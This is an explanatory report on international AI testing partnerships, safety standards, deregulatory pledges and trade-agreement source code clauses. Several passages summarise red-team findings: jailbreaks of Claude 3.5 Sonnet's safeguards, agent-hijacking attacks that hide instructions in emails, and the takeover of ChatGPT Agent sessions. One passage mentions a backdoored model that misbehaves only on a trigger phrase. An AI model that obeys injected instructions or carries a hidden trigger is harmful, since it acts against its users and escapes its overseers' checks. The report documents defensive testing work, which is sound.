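The British and Australian institutes will concentrate on cyber security under an agreement that links Australia to a more experienced tester. They plan to track how advanced models could be used to carry out attacks and to strengthen defences, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The department announced the agreement alongside new research from the British institute showing that AI systems were rapidly getting better at complex cyber attacks.

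Canada and South Korea chose a wider range of subjects. Their institutes will discuss AI-generated images and text as well as frontier models (the most capable ones), and will look for ways to test systems "from development through to deployment", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. They also plan to consider new ways to reduce risk, such as technical safeguards and specialised oversight tools. The announcement does not name any models or a first project.

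The *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026) adds a way to share secrets. The two governments will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US. If the British institute discovered that a model could reliably break into a type of controller that Canadian power companies use, a secure channel would let it warn Ottawa at once without telling potential attackers.

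Less encouragingly, the two countries were still only "exploring" coordinated evaluations 29 months after announcing the original partnership. Joint testing had evidently not become routine, and the word "exploring" leaves them free to decide against it.

Testing is the third of six subjects in the British-Norwegian statement, after hosting public computing work and developing military AI. According to the Cabinet Office's text, the British institute and AI Norway, a government AI body, will share good practice on testing and exchange knowledge of what advanced models can do. The two countries' cyber security agencies will take part where the subject concerns them. The defence item also uses the word "testing", but there it means checking whether jointly developed military systems are ready for use.

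The same two ministries coordinate all six subjects, so officials who learn of a dangerous model could quickly warn colleagues who host computers or buy military software, but the statement does not call for such warnings. Britain could help a Norwegian data centre install new chips next year and postpone every exchange on testing without departing from the text. All cooperation is also subject to "available resources".

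Australia and Canada set a 180-day deadline for their workplan. If the period began on the day they signed, the plan was due around 1 September 2026. It would be the most useful document for judging whether their institutes have moved from exchanging papers to running tests.

### Access, danger thresholds, publication and consequences

No published agreement guarantees that an institute can test a developer's models. Governments cannot easily promise this to each other, because companies own the models. The tests of Claude and o1 were possible because Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access before and after release, and the British institute had its own arrangements. South Korea's institute also agreed directly with a developer, Anthropic, to cooperate on safety evaluations of models and agents, according to Digital Today's *Science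 ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*.

This leaves a gap when a second government has no relationship with the developer. If a new company in California gives CAISI a model to test but ignores requests from the Australian government, Australia's agreements with Britain and Canada do not help. CAISI might also be unable to share the results, depending on its contract with the company.

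The published texts also set no thresholds for danger, such as how much help with a biological weapon would be too much, or how many cyber challenges a model may solve before its developer has to add safeguards. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based organisation with Chinese and foreign contributors, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, along with tests before deployment and a way to shut the system down.

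There is a reasonable case against writing test scores into an agreement between institutes. A score of 50 percent means little once developers have trained their models on similar problems, and the two institutes' cyber results for Claude show how much scores depend on the choice of tests. The governments could instead agree on a description of what to look for, such as whether a model enables an untrained person to carry out an attack that previously required an expert. Testers would then be looking for the same thing, though they would still disagree about individual cases.

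Publication is also optional. Donelan told Parliament that the British institute would share its progress with the world, but the official summary of its agreement with the US contains no promise to publish joint results. Australia and Canada treat the material they exchange as confidential by default, and Britain and Canada have arranged to share sensitive findings through intelligence channels. A short public summary giving the model's name, the subjects tested and the general result would usually be little help to an attacker, and the British and US institutes published at least that much in their two reports of 2024.

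Lastly, the institutes' agreements don't require the institutes to warn the public or even each other about a bad test result, or require the developer to fix the model or delay its release. For example, testers defeated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most jailbreak attempts, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The decision was probably defensible, because competing models had similar weaknesses and human experts still outperformed Claude in most of the biology tests. The same result would be far more alarming for a model that could seriously help someone make a pathogen, but the agreements still wouldn't require anyone to act on it.

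### The international network and other joint work

Much of the practical cooperation has involved more than two countries. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of working together on the science of AI safety (South Korea's presidential office, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). They also agreed to launch a network of publicly backed institutes that would align their research, standards and testing, according to UKTIN's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI safety institutes*.

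The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. By then American, British and Singaporean experts had led a trial exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The participants tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied document. They found that apparently minor differences in method could change the results. This matters for every agreement that promises to exchange findings, because testers in one country cannot safely rely on a score from another without knowing exactly how it was obtained.

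A second exercise, in early 2025, examined two openly available models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked how the models responded to requests involving privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI model that the institutes used as an automatic judge. Testers therefore cannot assume that a safeguard that works in English will work in another language, or that an automatic judge will detect when it fails.

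In mid-2025 the network turned to testing AI agents. Singapore led the tests for leaks of sensitive information and for fraud, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The participants said they were more interested in problems of method than in the models' scores, because testing agents was still new. Their report lists participants from nine members of the network, not including the US.

The network dropped "AI safety institutes" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in May 2026 that the British institute still shares its practices through the network. The new name fits the network's work so far fairly well, because its exercises have done more to improve testing methods than to judge particular models.

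American and British testers also continued to work on the same problems. In January 2025 the American institute published a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. British testers helped devise new attacks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the best earlier one. Testers using only the older attacks would have greatly underestimated the danger.

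In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. By combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, CAISI's testers could take over a session about half the time and act as the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Separately, the British institute attacked the safeguards meant to keep people from using OpenAI's models for biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen reports.

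Public evidence of joint testing in 2026 is harder to find. The announcements of the four 2026 agreements in the table describe plans and cite no joint test of a named model. Britain and Canada do mention a joint call in June, through their Five Eyes cyber security partnership, for organisations to act on AI-related cyber risks, but that call did not report a test. None of the announcements gives the number of staff who have moved between institutes, although exchanges have been a stated aim since 2024. Since the institutes keep much of their work confidential, they may have done considerably more than they have announced.

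### Informal exchange and formal duties

The best argument for keeping this cooperation informal is that a developer is more likely to hand over an unreleased model, perhaps with some of its safeguards switched off, if the testers cannot delay its launch. Myuhng-Joo Kim, the head of South Korea's institute, described it as a "sherpa" and not a regulator. Informal work is also easy to redirect, and the network moved from testing chatbots to testing agents in about half a year.

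The record supports much of this. The American and British institutes tested two unreleased models in their first nine months as partners, though no law required it. OpenAI fixed a serious flaw in a day because it wanted a safe product and its reputation was at stake. The British-American partnership also survived a change of government in both countries, at least formally.

Informal cooperation depends on the continued willingness of governments and developers. The US removed the joint test from its second agreement with the UK and redirected its partnerships with Japan and South Korea towards AI adoption, without having to justify either decision to its partners. When the US paused the Technology Prosperity Deal in December 2025, the public could not tell whether the institutes had stopped working together. Developers have mostly been willing to cooperate, but the institutes have no recourse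 against one that refuses.

This experience is not evidence that formal duties would achieve less, because no government has accepted any in a bilateral agreement on testing. The European Union is only partly comparable, but the European Commission has legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and also takes part in the network's informal exercises. A government can therefore combine legal powers with informal cooperation, although companies may be more guarded with a tester that can also fine them.

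Many countries also have little to exchange yet. The World Internet Conference's review of 24 countries, based on public information up to August 2026, found most of them weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting up institutions. A duty to run advanced tests would do little for an institute with six employees and no suitable computers. Help from a more experienced partner would be more useful, and an informal agreement is enough to arrange it.

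For Britain, the US and other countries that already have capable testers, vague wording seems a bigger problem than the lack of legal force. In 2024 the British and US governments promised at least one joint test, and their institutes ran two. They promised only to "explore" staff exchanges, and Britain and Canada were using the same word more than two years later. In a non-binding agreement, governments could promise to run two joint tests a year and publish a summary of each within three months. Developers could still refuse access, but it would be obvious if the governments stopped testing together.

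## Technical standards and policy alignment

Developers can ignore an AI safety institute's test, however good, until a law, a regulator or a large customer requires the results. Several partnerships therefore include plans for technical standards, and some also include broader promises about AI regulation.

### How a standard gains force

A standard usually becomes compulsory in four steps. Tests for agent hijacking, which American and British testers have studied, can serve as a hypothetical example.

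1. **Measurement method.** Testers agree on how to measure how often an agent obeys hidden instructions, including which attacks to use and how many attempts to make.
2. **Technical standard.** A standards body publishes the method, perhaps with a pass mark, such as obeying no more than one hidden instruction in 1,000.
3. **Conformity check.** A laboratory tests a product against the standard and issues a certificate.
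4. **Law or procurement.** A parliament requires the certificate before sale, or a health ministry buys only certified agents.

Companies sometimes seek certificates because customers like them. They can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling AI risks, but not that any of its models passed a safety test.

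Most of the bilateral texts stop at the second step.

| Text | Measurement | Standard | Conformity check | Law or procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK, September 2025 | Work towards best practices | Work towards best practices in developing standards | None | No standard required |
| US-Japan, October 2025 | Work towards best practices | Work on industry standards | None | No standard required |
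| US-India, February 2026 | None | None | None | General pledge on regulation |
| UK-Canada, October 2026 | Exchange evaluation methods | Develop interoperable security standards | "Recognition" of practices, undefined | No standard required |

The American summary of the British deal is even weaker. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the institutes will "exchange best practices", which does not require them to adopt the same practices.

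Under the Japanese deal, standards could also gain force through exports. In the Cabinet Office of Japan text, the two governments plan to promote exports of AI hardware, models and applications, and of "related standards". If a Vietnamese ministry bought such a package and wrote the package's standards into later contracts, those standards would have force in Vietnam without any agreement between Vietnam and the US.

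The US is also trying to shape standards for AI agents. In February 2026 it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative under NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. According to the press release carried by NewsX, industry will lead the work and NIST will "facilitate" interoperable and secure standards. The initiative could produce a good standard for resisting hijacking, but the release does not commit any government to requiring it.

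### Mapping one country's framework onto another's

Japan's deal includes a more specific plan than the British text. The two governments intend to promote mutual understanding of their AI guidelines, "with the goal of harmonizing practices as applicable to encourage interoperability". This at least identifies the documents that officials should compare, but "as applicable" leaves each side free to decide which practices to harmonise, and the text sets no deadline.

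In 2024, the Japan AI Safety Institute and NIST published two "crosswalks", tables that match items in Japan's AI guidelines for business with items in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's media and technology regulator published a crosswalk, a table that maps NIST's AI framework to Singapore's AI Verify. NIST's framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. AI Verify is a testing framework with a software toolkit, organised around eleven principles such as transparency, safety and fairness. Companies answer questions about their procedures, supply documents as evidence, and run technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness.

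Suppose a bank in Singapore uses a model to decide on loans. For AI Verify, it has recorded who is responsible for the model, where the training data came from, and how the approval rates of men and women compare. An American customer then asks whether the bank follows the NIST framework. One of that framework's outcomes is that an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. The bank can use the crosswalk between the two frameworks to find the matching records, and it may not need to repeat the test or write a second set of documents.

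The customer cannot tell from the crosswalk whether the results are good enough. If the model approves 60 percent of men and 54 percent of women, the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.9. One customer might accept that, while another might care more about whether the model wrongly rejects women who would have repaid. Neither framework sets a universal pass mark. AI Verify does not certify that a system is free of risk, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

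The crosswalk also does not require either regulator to accept the other's findings. It has limited relevance to the dangers that AI safety institutes study, because AI Verify's original technical tests were for conventional models that classify or predict from tables and images. Singapore has since added tools for testing chatbots, but the crosswalk is a table matching two sets of documents, so it cannot establish whether a model would help someone attack a power station.

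Britain and Canada want the interoperable security standards in their October 2026 renewal to lead to recognition. They will also identify priorities for later work on common international standards, according to the Cabinet Office. Interoperable standards let two countries keep different rules, as long as evidence gathered under one set can be used under the other, whereas a common standard would give them the same rule.

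Recognition could save a company work if a British buyer accepted a Canadian security check. But the two governments have not said who would grant recognition, or whether it would cover test results, certificates or only good practice. "AI security" could also mean mainly protection from attackers. Britain's 2025 code of practice on the cyber security of AI, which the European standards body ETSI used as the basis for a technical specification, concentrates on such threats, so a developer could follow it and still release a model that gives dangerous answers.

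### "Pro-innovation AI policy frameworks"

The American deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea share this phrase, but the verbs differ slightly. The British text uses "advancing", and the Japanese text uses both "promoting" and "advancing". The Korean version also includes "developing", according to the White House statement quoted by Hoodline (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. Sign 'Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD)'* reported that the two countries would jointly develop an innovation-friendly framework, which sounds firmer than the quoted wording.

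None of this wording defines "pro-innovation". In the White House text of the British deal, the fusion energy section refers to "harmonized, responsible, pro-innovation policy and regulation". The AI clause includes only "pro-innovation" from those three adjectives and does not mention regulation.

The White House said the Japanese and Korean deals will help to "align regulatory and standards approaches". In South Korea, the US also wants to reduce "operational burdens" on technology companies and remove barriers to new ways of hosting data. Heidlage and Ngiow's *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments* advises their consultancy's clients to watch for harmonisation of rules on AI and on where companies must keep data (data localisation). Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Republic of Korea issued Joint Fact Sheet* records more specific terms on digital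 services in a separate US-Korea fact sheet from November 2025.

The deal is not binding, and it is hard to identify anything that a government would have to do differently after signing it. If Britain wanted to require developers to test their most capable models before release, a minister could argue that the law was pro-innovation. The deal's preamble says both countries already have "pro-innovation legal and regulatory regimes". Britain used the term "pro-innovation" for its own approach to AI regulation in 2023, and the first of that approach's five principles is "safety, security and robustness".

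Lawyers at Pinsent Masons nevertheless thought the deal could influence British law. In the firm's *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*, Sarah Cameron pointed to an "apparent disconnect" between the memorandum and Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan says that innovation must come with effective assurance and protection for citizens, and she found no similar sentiments in the memorandum. Her colleague Cerys Wyn Davies urged Britain to follow its own course on data protection and copyright. She was encouraged that Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, had told the BBC that AI companies received no guarantees on copyright.

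Business groups can use the clause to argue for lighter rules. BritishAmerican Business called it an opportunity for a "more lenient, innovation-focused AI policy", as long as the two governments also balanced risks and safety. Some of its members feared that British policy could stifle innovation, and wanted it to differ from the EU's where EU-style rules would cause friction with the US. The clause's main practical effect is probably to give companies and American officials a sentence to cite when they oppose a bill.

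South Korea's experience suggests that these partnerships have a limited effect on legislation. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, less than three months after it signed its deal with the United States. The law requires companies to label some AI-generated content and places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, such as some used in health care and lending. The government planned to wait at least a year before imposing fines, but this is hard to attribute to the deal because Korean companies had also been asking for leniency.

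### The US-India pledge and its successor

India accepted stronger wording in a joint statement with the US that accompanied its signing of the Pax Silica Declaration in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The two countries "pledge to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" that advance innovation and promote investment, according to the text in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026). They also want to move beyond "the paralysis of fear", and they identify failure to lead in AI as a significant risk to the free world.

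The American side emphasized this. An account in News India Times (2026) called it a "landmark commitment" and a counter-narrative to "restrictive, fear-based regulatory regimes". But the statement names no law that either country will pass, repeal or keep unchanged, and it sets no date. It does mention "secure and trusted AI ecosystems", so India could defend a testing requirement as a way to build trust and attract investment.

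India had little to change because it had already concluded, in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, that it did not need a separate AI law at that stage. The pledge did not prevent narrower rules either. India's new requirements for online platforms to label AI-generated content took effect on the day it signed the declaration.

India has also described AI differently with Japan. In PMIndia's *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the two prime ministers recognised that choices about AI's design and governance will have long-term consequences for social welfare and the international order. The language about fear in the February statement therefore probably reflects considerable US influence.

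In June 2026 the US offered similar terms to a much larger group. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that thirty-five economies signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity at the second Pax Silica summit. The full text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, reuses much of the Indian statement but softens it.

| Subject | US-India, February 2026 | 35 signatories, June 2026 |
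|---|---|---|
| Promise | "Pledge to adopt and mainstream" | "Support the adoption of" |
| What they will adopt | "Regulatory regimes" | "Policies and frameworks" |
| Economic principle | "Free enterprise" | "Innovation, and fair competition" |
| Fear of AI | Move beyond its "paralysis" | Not mentioned |
| Whom regulation should help | Builders, coders, creators, startups and platforms | Builders, startups, workers, citizens, communities and platforms |

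The softer wording was presumably easier for governments with their own AI laws to sign. Both versions still aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" without committing signatories to any minimum safety requirement.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department under secretary who leads Pax Silica, presented the June statement as a choice about regulation, writing that the future of AI would depend on "who builds first" rather than who regulates first (Patel, 2026, *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*). Bean supports Pax Silica but found few tangible results by the summer, and notes criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused.

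### The EU's digital partnerships

The European Union has non-binding digital partnerships with Japan and South Korea (2022) and with Singapore and Canada (2023). Their AI terms mostly cover exchanging information about each side's rules and cooperating on research, standards and trustworthy AI. Ministers and European commissioners review the work in partnership councils. Japan's council held its third meeting in Tokyo in May 2025, and Canada's held its first in Montreal in December 2025, when the EU and Canada also signed a memorandum on AI. Singapore signed a separate arrangement on AI safety with the EU's AI Office in November 2024.

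The partnerships differ from the American deals because one party, the EU, has a detailed and binding AI law. The AI Act covers all four steps by which a standard gains force. European standards bodies write technical standards for the Act's requirements. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. Some systems also need a check by an approved outside body.

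None of the four partnerships exempts a company from this process. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a Korean company that sells software for screening job applicants in Lyon will have to show that it meets them, even if the software already complies with Korean law. Its existing test records could save time, particularly if Korean and European standards use the same testing method.

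The EU AI Act allows assessment bodies in another country to do the work of European ones if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country, but a digital partnership is not such an agreement. The EU already has mutual recognition agreements with Japan and Canada for some products, such as radio equipment. Extending this approach to AI would require both sides to agree on what the bodies must check and how to supervise them, which is considerably harder than exchanging information.

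The EU has joined Pax Silica without giving up this system. The Commission signed the declaration on 25 June 2026 to help secure AI supply chains, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). A month later, replying to a parliamentary resolution, it welcomed Parliament's call for the EU to remain sovereign in enforcing its digital laws (European Commission, 2026).

### The American case against global governance

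Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the fullest statement of American policy at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that AI governance must serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". In his view, a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies from competition, keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and increases the danger that governments will use AI for tyrannical control.

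He accepted some regulation, saying that the public must be able to trust AI and that the administration wanted a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property and to prevent censorship. He preferred to update the rules for particular sectors and uses. A medical regulator, for instance, would adapt its existing rules to a diagnostic model. This approach gives companies familiar rules, but it is less suited to general-purpose models, because no sector's regulator is clearly responsible for a model that can write poetry, diagnose a rash and help with a cyber attack.

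Some of Kratsios's argument is hard to reconcile with American diplomacy. He told governments to make their own rules, but on the day India signed the Pax Silica Declaration, the US announced a joint pledge with India on the kind of regulation both countries would adopt. He also said that the US wanted to work with local technologies "rather than imposing global standards", but the executive order behind the export programme is meant to spread American standards and governance models worldwide. One could reply that a standard isn't imposed on a country that freely adopts it, although that is less convincing if the country also needs American chips.

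The US also restricts AI itself when it sees a security danger. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). At the Pax Silica summit that month, Helberg urged governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", but he also defended releasing the most advanced models carefully. India had asked for more predictable access, so its pledge on regulation had evidently not settled the matter. Its technology ministry secretary, S. Krishnan, said the Americans had given an assurance that they would not cut off technology once they had provided it, according to Patel.

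Kratsios repeated his position at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He said that a "global regulator" would not secure prosperity and cited American work with developers on testing new models, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Brussels Report (2026) found that Helberg wants Pax Silica to help shape an alternative to UN initiatives such as the Global Digital Compact.

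Other governments want more international coordination. The EU called the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, a "unique moment", according to the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Kratsios had said the dialogue maintained an atmosphere of fear. The Cabinet Office noted that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN in September.

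### Alignment without a minimum

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in September 2026 that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Policy alignment between two governments could contribute to such a race even if neither wanted one.

Suppose Britain requires a three-month safety evaluation before a developer releases a powerful model, and its partner requires none. The two governments could align their rules if Britain dropped the evaluation or the partner introduced one. They could also keep their own rules and accept each other's models. But then a developer could avoid the evaluation by releasing its model from the partner country, and British developers would have good reason to ask for the same freedom. Protection would increase only if the partner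 adopted the evaluation, and a promise of "pro-growth" regulation gives it little reason to do that. If both governments had first agreed that every such model needs an evaluation, they could not drop it when aligning their rules.

There is little evidence so far that the American partnerships have lowered protection in this way. South Korea's AI law and India's labelling rules each took effect on or after the day the country agreed to pro-innovation language. But a government might drop a proposal before publishing it, which outsiders would have trouble detecting. Alignment can also raise standards, because companies that want access to a large market often adopt its stricter rules elsewhere.

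A minimum testing standard also has drawbacks. If governments chose a poor test, they could force developers to keep running it long after it stopped being useful. Small companies would find compliance harder than large ones, as Kratsios's argument about protecting established firms implies. Governments could avoid much of this by covering only the most capable models and specifying which dangers to test for, while letting testers update the methods.

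Countries could agree on common AI safety standards without creating a global regulator. In November 2026 Guterres suggested starting with such standards, a system for evaluating risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. In civil aviation, countries already agree on minimum safety standards through a UN agency, while national authorities license pilots and inspect aircraft. Two governments could similarly write minimum AI safety standards into a bilateral memorandum and leave enforcement to their own regulators, which would be compatible with Kratsios's demand that AI governance be local.

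## Trade rules on source code and digital regulation

Most binding promises between governments that affect AI are in trade agreements. Some of these promises limit what a regulator may demand from a developer. If one government breaks such a promise, the other can often take it to dispute settlement, which no agreement between AI safety institutes allows.

Trade agreement articles that mention AI by name tend to impose weak obligations. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, for example, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore "shall endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI. Stronger obligations cover software in general, including the software developers use to build and run AI models. The most disputed of these is the source code clause, which, with listed exceptions, bars a government from requiring access to software source code (the instructions that programmers write).

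These clauses are common. A 2024 policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues), finds them in Britain's agreements with the EU, Australia, Singapore and Ukraine, and in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain has joined.

### The clause in the UK-Ukraine agreement

Britain and Ukraine signed their Digital Trade Agreement, which includes AI provisions, in March 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed UK and Ukraine Digital Trade Agreement*. It took effect on 1 September 2024, according to the British government's page *UK-Ukraine Digital Trade Agreement*. Its source code clause is one of the more permissive, because British negotiators had by then responded to some criticism of older versions.

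Under the agreement's basic rule, which Jones and colleagues quote, neither Britain nor Ukraine may require "the transfer of, or access to, source code" if the software belongs to a person or company from the other country. The agreement does not stop either government from demanding code from its own companies or those of third countries.

A footnote extends the ban to "an algorithm embedded in the source code" but not to the same algorithm expressed in any other form, including prose. A regulator may therefore require a written explanation of how a system works.

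The agreement does not define source code, and Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition either. On a broad reading, the term could include training data. It is also unclear whether it includes a model's weights. Programmers do not write the weights, which suggests they are not source code, but a lawyer could argue that weights, like code, determine what the computer does.

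Under the main exception, a regulator, a court or a "designated conformity assessment body" may require a company to preserve its code and make it available for an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. Regulators and courts may also impose remedies afterwards. The government must prevent unauthorised disclosure of the code. The ban also does not apply to code that a company hands over under a freely negotiated contract or publishes under an open-source licence.

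Trade agreements usually also have general exceptions for measures that protect public morals, public order or health. Jones and colleagues cite legal scholars who think AI regulators could use these to demand source code only in exceptional, high-risk cases.

Only governments can normally enforce the clause. A Ukrainian company that objects to a British demand would have to persuade its government to bring a dispute. The digital agreement amends the two countries' free trade agreement, so that agreement's dispute procedure probably applies. Under that procedure, the governments consult, then an arbitration panel rules. If the loser does not comply, the winner may suspend some trade benefits. Ukraine is unlikely to bring a complaint because it relies on British military aid, so the clause matters more as a model for other agreements than as a rule Ukraine would enforce.

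### Asking for a model's training code

A company in Kyiv might train a model to find tumours in chest X-rays and want to sell it to private clinics in Britain. Its training code would select the images, adjust the model and measure its errors. Before the model goes on sale, the British medicines regulator would want to know how the company did this.

| Who would get what | Position under the clause |
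|---|---|
| The regulator, the training code, while examining this model | Permitted, if the regulator protects the code from disclosure |
| The regulator, a written description of the algorithm | Permitted, because the ban does not cover prose |
| A private firm designated to assess medical devices, the code | Permitted |
| A private AI auditor without any designation, the code | Doubtful |
| A patients' group with a new legal right to inspect code before launch | Barred, unless the general health exception applies |
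| A government archive that collects every foreign seller's code, with no examination planned | Probably barred |
| A clinic, the code, as a term of a freely negotiated contract | Permitted |

The archive would be the most interesting case for an arbitration panel. Britain could argue that it was collecting the code for future inspections, and Ukraine could reply that a future inspection does not count unless someone has planned it. The auditor's position is uncertain because the agreement does not define "designated conformity assessment body". This is a practical problem for Britain, which hopes private firms will do much of its AI auditing.

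If the National Health Service bought the model, the clause might not apply, since these agreements typically exclude government procurement. But Jones and colleagues point out that the exclusion may not extend along the supply chain. For example, a hospital might buy a scanning service from one company that licenses the model from another, so the hospital would have no contract with the second company.

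The CPTPP, an older agreement, would leave the regulator in a weaker position. Its exception lets governments require changes to source code to make it comply with the law, but does not provide for access to the code. Jones and colleagues recommend that Britain seek to renegotiate the exception.

Neither agreement includes the US or China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, so neither would prevent Britain from requiring OpenAI to hand over its training code. Britain has no general AI law that would require this and relies on sector regulators instead, according to the International Trade Administration's *United Kingdom Country Commercial Guide*.

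### Testing without source code

Testers can learn a good deal about a model without seeing any code, by sending it inputs and examining the outputs ("black-box" testing). In their published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the American and British institutes mostly set the models tasks and scored the results. A government could require tests like these without breaching the Ukrainian clause.

Testers often reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Jones and colleagues worry that "source code" might include APIs, in which case the clause could obstruct even black-box tests. This reading seems strained, because using an API does not reveal the code behind it, but adding a sentence that excludes APIs would settle the question.

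Auditors can assess a model more thoroughly with "white-box" access, which lets them examine its weights and internal activity. They may also want the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Black-box tests of the X-ray model could show that it misses more tumours in women, while the training code and data might show that the company had discarded most of the women's scans. Auditors who see only outputs can also give a bad system a good report, which is worse than no report if buyers trust it.

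Inspecting a model's code is more useful for some dangers than for others. Asking a model for help making a pathogen is a better way to find out whether it would give that help than reading its training code, which could look much the same for a harmless model. But if a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase, black-box testers may never type that phrase. In that case, weights and training records would probably be more useful than code alone, but it is unclear whether the clause applies to them.

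### The effect on the EU's AI Act

The best-documented case of a source code clause influencing AI law comes from the European Union. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued in 2022 that accountability would suffer if trade law restricted access to source code. She also co-wrote the Oxford brief, which cites a 2023 article by the news site Euractiv and reports that the EU had to narrow its regulatory ambitions while drafting the AI Act to keep the law consistent with EU trade commitments.

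The Act still gives regulators access to code. Under Article 74, national authorities can obtain the source code of a high-risk system if they give reasons, need it to check compliance, and have exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. Trade commitments therefore seem to have narrowed these powers without removing them. It is hard to tell how much of the narrowing came from trade law, since developers had their own reasons to want their code kept secret.

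The EU has continued to agree to such clauses. Its digital trade agreement with Singapore, which took effect in February 2026, bans forced transfers of source code. Portugal Global's *EU Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* presents the ban as protection from "protectionist practices". In *Key points on EU Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC feared that the drafting could limit regulators' ability to enforce the AI Act. The digital rights network EDRi (2025) argued that such bans could severely limit audits of AI systems despite their exceptions for public authorities.

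A motion in the European Parliament sought clarity on whether the agreement was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and digital laws. Parliament approved the agreement without that clarification, according to EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*. The blog post *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2024) notes that the two sides do "reaffirm their right to regulate" in Article 3. This would help a regulator in a dispute, though a panel would still have to weigh it against the specific ban.

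### Proposed revisions and the case for the clause

Jones and colleagues would prefer to drop source code clauses and rely on trade secret law. World Trade Organization (WTO) members already have to protect confidential business information against unfair commercial use, and a company can enforce that protection itself in a national court. Jones and colleagues see little evidence that the clauses add much, because the governments that force companies to disclose code have not signed agreements containing them.

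New Zealand had already stopped negotiating source code clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP version did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in algorithms. The US had also withdrawn its support for such clauses in October 2023 to keep room to regulate AI, but it reversed course under President Trump.

If Britain keeps the clause, the authors want it to define source code narrowly and exclude APIs. They would also permit any assessment carried out "by or on behalf of" a regulator, which would remove doubt about whether a private auditor hired by the regulator qualifies. Their version would let workers, consumers and researchers get information about a system before its launch, and let parties to a dispute get it in mediation or arbitration as well as in court.

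Since negotiators cannot foresee every AI law, the authors also suggest a broad exemption, modeled on a clause in the EU's agreement with New Zealand that lets each side adopt the measures it "deems appropriate" to protect personal data. An equivalent for AI would give regulators nearly complete freedom, which a government could abuse to copy a foreign company's code in the name of AI regulation.

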